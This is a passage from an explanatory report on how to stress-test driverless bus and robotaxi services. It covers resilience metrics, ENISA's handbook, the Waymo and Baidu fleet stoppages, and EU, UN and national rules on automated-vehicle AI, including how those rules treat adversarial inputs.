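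The loss figures of 58% and 80% are wrong in a less obvious way. They are the drops from 100% to the lowest levels, but the formula requires areas. ECHO's true loss depends on what its recovery rate means. At 17% an hour, it would have recovered in under four hours, not 279. If 17 is instead the total rise in percentage points, ECHO got back to only 59%. Assuming a steady recovery, its loss would then be about 140 hours of full service, compared with about 82 hours if it had recovered fully.

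The formulas are fine, but the two cases can be safely compared only by their residual functionality. A program could catch such errors by checking that t1, t2, t3 and t4 are in the right order. If the service hasn't recovered by the end of the test, the result should be "not recovered" rather than a number.

### ENISA's stress tests on paper

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, takes a broader and less mathematical approach. ENISA's *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025) is mainly for national authorities that supervise critical services. It defines a cyber stress test as a targeted assessment of whether organisations can withstand serious cybersecurity incidents, recover from them and keep providing critical services. The test has five steps:

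1. The authority chooses the sector, the operators and the systems to test. It sets the objectives and a rough scenario, and brings in people with relevant knowledge, such as grid operators or the police.
2. It chooses a test method, refines the scenario, picks metrics such as time to detect and time to recover, and sets a timetable.
3. It explains the test to the operators and supports them while they complete it independently.
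4. It compares the results with the metrics and looks for gaps, including suppliers on which several operators depend.
5. It makes recommendations, checks later whether the operators have followed them, and records what to improve in the next test.

The stress test is mostly a questionnaire that operators fill in. It is cheap and safe because nobody attacks a live system, but operators can be wrong about their own defences. ENISA also acknowledges that operators may withhold information in a mandatory test for fear of sanctions, and that a voluntary test may produce incomplete data.

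The handbook's best idea is to raise the stress level in stages and assume at each stage that the previous defences have failed. Its example starts with a phishing email to a hospital's back office and ends with an attack on medical devices. For a shuttle line, the questions might be:

- **Level 1:** One traffic light goes dark. Can a shuttle cross the junction without help?
- **Level 2:** Every traffic light on the line goes dark, and the shuttles ask for help. How many requests can staff answer per minute, and how soon would they notice a backlog?
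- **Level 3:** The mobile network fails too. Where does each shuttle stop, and who moves it?

An operator could answer the first question with a reassuring sentence, but the second needs a number that someone could check in a live exercise.

### Should a test name the threat?

All these methods start from a scenario, but the real event may be worse. *Stress-Testing the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures Exposed to Polycrises* (Jovanović, 2025) extends DIN SPEC 91461 to extreme threats, including several crises that make each other worse. The extended method uses indicators for both the threat and the infrastructure, and follows the infrastructure through risk analysis, preparation, absorption, recovery and adaptation.

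For a shuttle line, the threat indicators might include the number of junctions with no working traffic lights and whether the mobile network still works. The indicators for the line itself might include the number of staff on duty and the charge left in the batteries. Scoring these indicators would make a pass more informative, because coping with five failed junctions is very different from coping with 50. But for an unprecedented threat, many of the scores would have to be educated guesses.

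Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, in *Threat-agnostic resilience* (2025), argue that predefined scenarios miss failures that spread from one system to another and new combinations of threats. In the Texas power crisis of 2021, for example, extreme cold disrupted both the gas supply and the power stations that depended on it. The researchers propose judging a system by five traits that should help against any threat. The shuttle examples are illustrative.

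| Trait | Meaning | Example on a shuttle line |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Parts can be separated and replaced | A failed ticketing system doesn't stop the shuttles |
| Distributedness | Functions don't depend on one centre | A second control room can take over |
| Redundancy | Critical parts have backups | Each shuttle has two mobile connections |
| Diversity | The parts differ from one another | The two connections use different networks |
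| Plasticity | The system can change how it works | Shuttles can switch to a shorter route |

Some of these traits are measurable. One measure of diversity is the Shannon index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the fleet that uses software version i. If every shuttle runs the same version, H is 0, and one bug can stop them all. With two versions in equal shares, H is 0.69. But the index doesn't show whether the two versions have a bug in common, and testers have to repeat many of the tests for a second version.

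A test can also leave the cause of a failure unspecified. Testers might disconnect the control room for two hours, without saying whether a fire, a hacker or a broken cable caused it, and measure how the service performs. This avoids long arguments about which attack is most plausible.

The best argument for using scenarios is that a concrete cause shows which parts fail together. A power cut can disable traffic lights, the mobile network and the depot's chargers at the same time. Testers who switch off one function at a time might find that the line survives each loss without discovering that it can't survive all three at once. Scenarios also give staff something specific to practise.

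The most comprehensive evidence on current practice is *A scoping review and stress testing framework*, in which Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes (2026) reviewed academic methods for stress-testing infrastructure. They found that most scenarios centre on a particular hazard and that the tests neglect recovery and adaptation, which supports part of the criticism. But they also value scenarios for exposing the point at which a system fails, which ordinary risk assessments often miss.

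The two approaches are compatible. Trump and colleagues include stress tests in their framework because structural measures alone may not capture how parts affect each other during a disruption. *Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure* (Linkov, Trump and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a tiered method that combines tests to find the failing component with tests of how the whole system recovers. A bus operator could first remove functions without specifying a cause, then use a few scenarios to find which functions are likely to be lost together.

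### When whole fleets stopped

Driverless bus lines are still too small to show what happens when hundreds of vehicles stop, but robotaxi fleets are large enough and have had several unplanned stress tests since the summer of 2025.

| Event | Vehicles affected | Duration | Cause | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, July 2025 | About 50 | About 10 minutes; no local rides until morning | Mass booking as a prank | No reported role in moving the cars |
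| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stops | Surge in requests from about 5 pm; no rides from 5:55 pm until the next day | Power cut and dark traffic lights | Too slow to answer the surge |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | At least 100 | Up to two hours for passengers | Suspected system failure | Role unclear; a passenger's emergency calls failed |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Dozens | Hours, according to a witness | Congestion after fireworks | Role unclear; many people lost mobile service |

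Riley Walz carried out the prank in July 2025, Bedigan (2025) reports, though news reports often date it to October, when he made it public. Fifty people went to a dead-end street at dusk, and each ordered a Waymo. The cars left after about 10 minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee and blocked bookings within two blocks until morning, according to Briefly's *Man Launches "World's First Waymo DDoS"*, a repost of a Futurism article.

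Each booking was valid and came from a real person, so no format check or digital signature would have stopped it. Fortune (2026) cites the prank in an article on robotaxi security, in which experts expect attackers to target the systems around a vehicle rather than its steering. People can summon an on-demand shuttle to a dead end, but not a bus on a fixed route.

The December power cut is the best documented of the four. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

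In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The vehicles stood still for at least 53 hours in total, although Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure seems to count stops rather than vehicles, because only 829 Waymo cars were in the area and some stopped more than once. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

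The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. It also reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If all of them had been on duty and handling only these 829 cars, each would have been responsible for about 12. The true number was probably higher, since Waymo also operates in other cities, but the company declined to give the ratio.

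Less is known about the stoppage of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan. It began at 8:57 pm, and a suspected system failure triggered the vehicles' safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 vehicles stopped. Gioino (2026) writes that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

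The doors did open, but GDN Online reports that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One man was stuck in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The car's emergency line repeatedly hung up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stationary cars, Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

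Four weeks later, Baidu still hadn't commented on the cause, and China had suspended new permits for automated vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without knowing the cause, other operators can't check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

The jam on 4 July, in which some Waymo cars ran out of power, combined heavy traffic with poor communications. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, said in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with a working connection, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

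### When does a safe stop become a hazard?

One bus that stops in a traffic lane causes a delay, but 20 that stop at the same time can block each other, tow trucks and ambulances. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others in December. He suggests that remote staff may have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle separately.

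Smith also wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition. In his view, a vehicle that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as Level 4. That seems right for a fleet, because the risk of a stop depends on how many other vehicles are stopping nearby. For example, if six buses have to stop on a stretch of road with lay-by space for three, at least three must stop elsewhere.

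When buses need human approval, the service's resilience also depends on having enough staff to answer their requests. For example, a control room might have two staff, each of whom needs a minute to answer a request. During a power cut, every bus drives for five minutes before reaching a junction where the traffic lights are out, and must then ask for permission to cross. With ten buses and evenly spaced requests, staff can keep up, and each bus waits for about a minute. With 20 buses, each gets an answer only once every ten minutes, so it spends five minutes driving and five standing. At any moment, half the buses are blocking a junction, even though none of them is faulty. A third member of staff would cut the wait to less than two minutes.

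A procedure can work for years and then fail as the fleet grows. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including requirements for backup staff in catastrophic failures.

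More staff won't help if the connection fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, though Waymo blames the backlog. Some of Waymo's own facilities also lost power, so the company began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. Testing one function at a time would miss this kind of joint failure.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a different division of labour for crises, which they call human-in-command. People set the goals and limits, and the machines act within them without needing approval for each action. They also warn that stress and too much information impair human judgement, which is another reason not to send hundreds of separate questions to a control room.

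Waymo staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alarm. But a false entry, whether made by mistake or by an attacker, could affect every car in the region.

Cars that ask fewer questions also have to handle more situations correctly on their own. During the December power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions. A car that misreads a police officer's signals and crosses a dark junction could be more dangerous than one that waits.

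The functionality curve needs an addition to handle such cases. When Waymo suspended its service in December, residual functionality fell to zero once the last trips had ended, so the service would have failed almost any minimum requirement. Yet suspending it earlier would probably have been better for the city. A strict limit on lost service could therefore encourage an operator to keep sending vehicles into blocked streets.

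Testers could avoid this by plotting a second curve that shows how much of the street's normal traffic still gets through, and by automatically failing any operator whose buses block emergency vehicles, even if it kept its service running. An operator that withdrew its buses in time would then score badly on service but pass on safety.

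## What do laws and standards require?

A city and an operator can agree on their own limits for a stress test, but the law also sets some requirements. Which law applies depends partly on where a component is installed. If a vision model on a driverless bus fails to report a pedestrian in plain view, EU vehicle rules apply. If the same model runs on a camera at a tram crossing, those rules don't apply, and the EU's AI Act may or may not apply.

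### The camera on the bus

Manufacturers in the EU need *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before they can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated driving systems. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a predefined route, so it suits a bus line. A country can also allow trials under its own law.

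The manufacturer must explain how the system recognises and responds to hazards. The authority audits this explanation and the manufacturer's safety management, then arranges tests of selected scenarios on a track and on public roads. Simulations can count as evidence if the manufacturer shows they are realistic enough. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report safety problems.

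A bus would fail such a test if it drove into a clearly visible pedestrian dummy. But most of the scenarios test how the bus handles a traffic situation without giving it bad data about that situation.

The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), goes further, but only for vehicles that park themselves. It lists tests in which someone deliberately disturbs the system. The last column gives the type of wrong input each test is likely to produce.

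| Test | What the tester does | Likely wrong input |
|---|---|---|
| Covered sensor | Covers the sensors that watch the vehicle's path | Malformed |
| Sensor failure | Cuts a sensor's data connection | Malformed |
| Lost radio link | Interrupts the signal between vehicle and infrastructure | Malformed |
| Infrastructure failure | Causes a critical fault in the external equipment | Depends on the fault |
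| Special objects | Places objects in the path that sensors detect poorly | Incorrect |

None of these tests requires an adversarial input. The special-objects test is closest to the case of the missed pedestrian, because the model may fail even though every sensor works. The regulation's examples of special objects are those with a very uniform surface, weak contrast with the background or a reflective surface. An authority can request additional scenarios, so it could ask for a test with a child in dark clothing.

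Several of the collision tests use the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the system can detect and react to. A self-parking vehicle must avoid all collisions with people in its path, so choosing a larger dummy doesn't make it legal for the vehicle to hit a small child. But a test with that dummy might not reveal that the vehicle would hit the child.

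The amendment also lifts a sales limit for self-parking vehicles. Other fully automated vehicles still depend on a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year in the EU. That limit matters to a robotaxi company but hardly affects a city that needs a dozen shuttles. A driverless bus on a city street therefore doesn't have to pass the sensor tests in the table, although it drives among far more people than a self-parking car, which is limited to 30 km/h in a car park.

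### Attacks on the bus

UN Regulation 155 is relevant if somebody caused the error on purpose. It has applied to all new cars, buses and lorries in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management certificate, valid for up to three years, and has to assess the risks for each vehicle type. Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 for this.

The manufacturer then has to test whether its protective measures work, and the authority repeats a sample of those tests, focusing on high risks. The regulation doesn't prescribe particular attacks. Its annex lists threats such as forged V2X messages and false satellite signals, but not a pattern on a jacket that hides a pedestrian from a vision model. Manufacturers also have to consider relevant risks that aren't on the list, so an authority could insist on a test with such a pattern, but it could also accept a risk assessment that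 doesn't mention one.

Regulation 155 covers attacks, so it does not apply when the model misses a pedestrian because of glare from low sun. The approval rules for the driving system have to cover that case, and ISO 21448 is the usual guide.

### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

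There are two sets of rules. One is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval. It is number 185 and covers buses as well as cars and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries normally have six months after formal notice to object to a new UN regulation, so this one can't take effect before late December.

The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries without type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, monitor them after launch, and produce a *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

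The summary doesn't mention adversarial or corrupted inputs. A good safety case would still have to cover them, because a manufacturer can hardly argue that a bus detects pedestrians reliably without considering glare, dirt and tampering. How thoroughly it covers them will depend on the auditor.

UN expert groups screened existing vehicle regulations for problems with automated vehicles and submitted 92 amendments to 88 of the regulations. They also concluded that urban shuttles might need to be considered as a separate category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

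### Why the AI Act hardly reaches the bus

The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, but it leaves most products that already have their own approval system, including road vehicles, to the rules for those products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, only a few of the act's articles apply directly to such vehicles. The requirements on robustness are not among them, so they do not directly cover the software that a driverless bus uses to recognise pedestrians.

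The high-risk requirements in the *EU AI Act* can still affect the bus indirectly. Article 109 requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts new technical rules for automated vehicles. This duty has applied only since 27 July 2026, and the Commission adopted the self-parking tests before that, in March. "Take into account" is also weaker than "comply with", so it's unclear how much will change.

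The July amendment also lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles to check whether it meets the high-risk requirements. The country must first adopt a framework, and the manufacturer must agree a test plan with the authority. A city could use such a test to find out how a bus performs against Article 15, even though the bus doesn't have to comply with it.

### The camera at the tram crossing

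The camera at the crossing needs no vehicle approval, but the AI Act applies to it in full if it is a *safety component* in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give this condition a surprisingly narrow interpretation.

First, the organisation using the system must be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems, such as networked traffic control. Second, the country must have designated that organisation as a critical entity, meaning one that provides an essential service. The system can therefore be high-risk if a designated road authority runs the camera, but probably isn't if a tram company runs it, although the danger to pedestrians is the same.

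In Barcelona, the city's IT institute ran the street cameras and tram operators were supposed to use the data, so even the first condition could have been hard to apply. A supplier may not know whether the second is met, because countries can keep the designation confidential. The Commission suggests that suppliers can build their systems to the high-risk standard, and that buyers can demand this in a contract without revealing whether they have been designated. A city that wants a reliable camera should probably demand it anyway.

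The camera also has to count as a safety component. Under the draft guidelines, this depends on whether an AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a platform that only analyses traffic flow is not. Software used solely for cybersecurity is also excluded, which would probably rule out the IRIS project's attack detection tools. The draft does include a translation tool for drivers and control room staff, though this example is less convincing.

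The law better supports treating a camera that warns of pedestrians as a safety component, although a supplier could argue that it falls outside the draft's definition because it protects people rather than rails or signals. *Recital 55* of the AI Act refers to protecting infrastructure "or the health and safety of persons". The July amendment then defined a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A pedestrian camera fits that definition well.

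The Commission published the draft on 19 May, before the new definition became law. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version could remove the contradiction.

### What Article 15 asks for

If the camera is high-risk, Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside it, such as a frozen image, and in its surroundings, such as low sun. The article suggests backups as one solution, which here could mean a second sensor at the crossing.

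It also requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures against manipulated training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost exactly the definition of an adversarial input. The law is therefore more explicit about adversarial inputs to pole-mounted cameras than to cameras used to steer a bus.

But Article 15 prescribes no test and no maximum number of missed pedestrians. The supplier has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Delays to those standards were one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which should have applied from August 2026. The new dates are:

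| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses, including road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, with most of them not applying directly to road vehicles |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model range, so a supplier could still sell new units of an unchanged 2027 camera in 2029. If the camera is meant for a public authority, the exemption ends in August 2030.

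Regulation 2026/1744 also lets a connected product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the supplier would still have to deal with glare.

### Duties of the operator

Two EU directives apply to organisations rather than products. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers other threats, such as floods and sabotage. Each EU country turns them into national law.

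Annex I of NIS2, which lists sectors of high criticality, includes road authorities but has no separate entry for bus companies. The CER Directive does list public transport operators. If a country designates one of these operators as critical, it automatically falls under NIS2 as well.

NIS2 requires the operator to manage its cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to check whether its measures work. The operator must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. ENISA's handbook describes one way authorities can test such operators, but the directive doesn't require testing vision models with false images.

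The CER Directive requires critical entities to assess their risks at least every four years and to take measures that keep their services running. Countries had until 17 July 2026 to designate these entities. An operator notified of its designation in August 2026 would have nine months, until May 2027, to complete its first assessment.

Neither directive would do much to address a single failure to detect a pedestrian. The operator might not have to report the error under these rules if glare caused it and the trams kept running. But if an attacker had sent a false "clear" message to every crossing on the line, the operator would find it hard to avoid reporting the attack and answering questions about prevention. Changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

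### Standards for AI and for buses

Laws often leave the technical details to standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The most relevant standard for the vision model on the bus is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It gives developers guidance on the whole life of an AI component in a road vehicle, from the first safety requirements and the choice of training data to monitoring in service.

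In the missed-pedestrian scenario, the developer would have to define which people the model must detect and in what conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, and explain what the rest of the bus does when the model fails. This would be a good place to require separate results for children and wheelchair users. But the document sets no universal maximum miss rate, and as a "publicly available specification" it has less formal backing than a full ISO standard.

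The first part of ISO 21734, from 2022, provides a general framework for testing the connectivity and safety functions of automated buses. The second part, still a draft, is supposed to add performance requirements and test procedures. These could be very useful to a city, because general vehicle tests rarely cover stops, doors or standing passengers. The standard focuses on whether the connectivity and safety functions work, rather than whether the machine learning resists manipulation.

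The French research project PRISSMA has requirements for evaluating AI in urban shuttles that combine simulation, test tracks and real roads. Its threat catalogue highlights roadside attacks on perception systems. The requirements are not legally binding, but they could influence French approvals.

France already approves the complete automated public transport system on a particular route, not just the vehicle. An independent body assesses the safety file before passengers can ride. This approach seems better suited to the tram crossing than the EU's separate treatment of vehicles and infrastructure, because the assessor can ask what happens when the roadside camera and the bus both fail to detect the same person.

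### The UK, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is hard to test because a vehicle may have fewer accidents overall than human drivers but still miss people whom any human driver would notice. The government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

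In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without type approval. If a defect appears, the federal regulator can investigate and demand a recall. The regulator might therefore learn of the missed pedestrian only after a collision. States decide whether and how driverless vehicles may operate on their roads.

China relies more on mandatory national standards. Its vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Unlike UN Regulation 155, it includes detailed test methods. Authorities can also intervene quickly, as they did when they suspended new permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

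These differences may shrink. China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work on the global technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But a country that votes for such a regulation has to consider adopting it into its own law, and can decide against it.

### Fixed tests or a safety argument?

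Regulators can give every bus the same tests, or they can ask each manufacturer to argue that its bus is safe and then audit the argument. The UN's new rules rely mainly on audited safety arguments, supported by tests. The EU's self-parking rules add a list of fixed scenarios, although each authority sets the pass marks.

The results of fixed tests are easy to compare and hard to dispute. A bus that hits the dummy fails, however good the manufacturer's documents are. A small city without its own AI experts can understand the result and repeat the test after a software update.

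However, a manufacturer can prepare for a known test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only then. A similar problem can arise with machine learning even without cheating, because engineers who train and adjust a model until it detects the standard dummy may learn little about how it reacts to a real child with an umbrella.

Fixed tests are also too small to prove that an error is rare. To show that a bus misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without a miss.

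A safety argument can combine such runs with simulations, road data and an analysis of the backup sensors, and it can address the low sun and the school on this route. If researchers publish a new attack, the manufacturer can add it without waiting for a change in the law. But the argument covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and they have an interest in a favourable conclusion. The auditor may lack the expertise to challenge them, and the public usually can't read the documents.

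*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology". A sensible next step would be to require the safety argument and also test every driverless bus against a short list of disturbances: a frozen camera, low sun, a false V2X message and an adversarial pattern on a pedestrian dummy. Authorities could publish these categories but keep the exact patterns, positions and timing secret, so that manufacturers couldn't train their models on the test cases.
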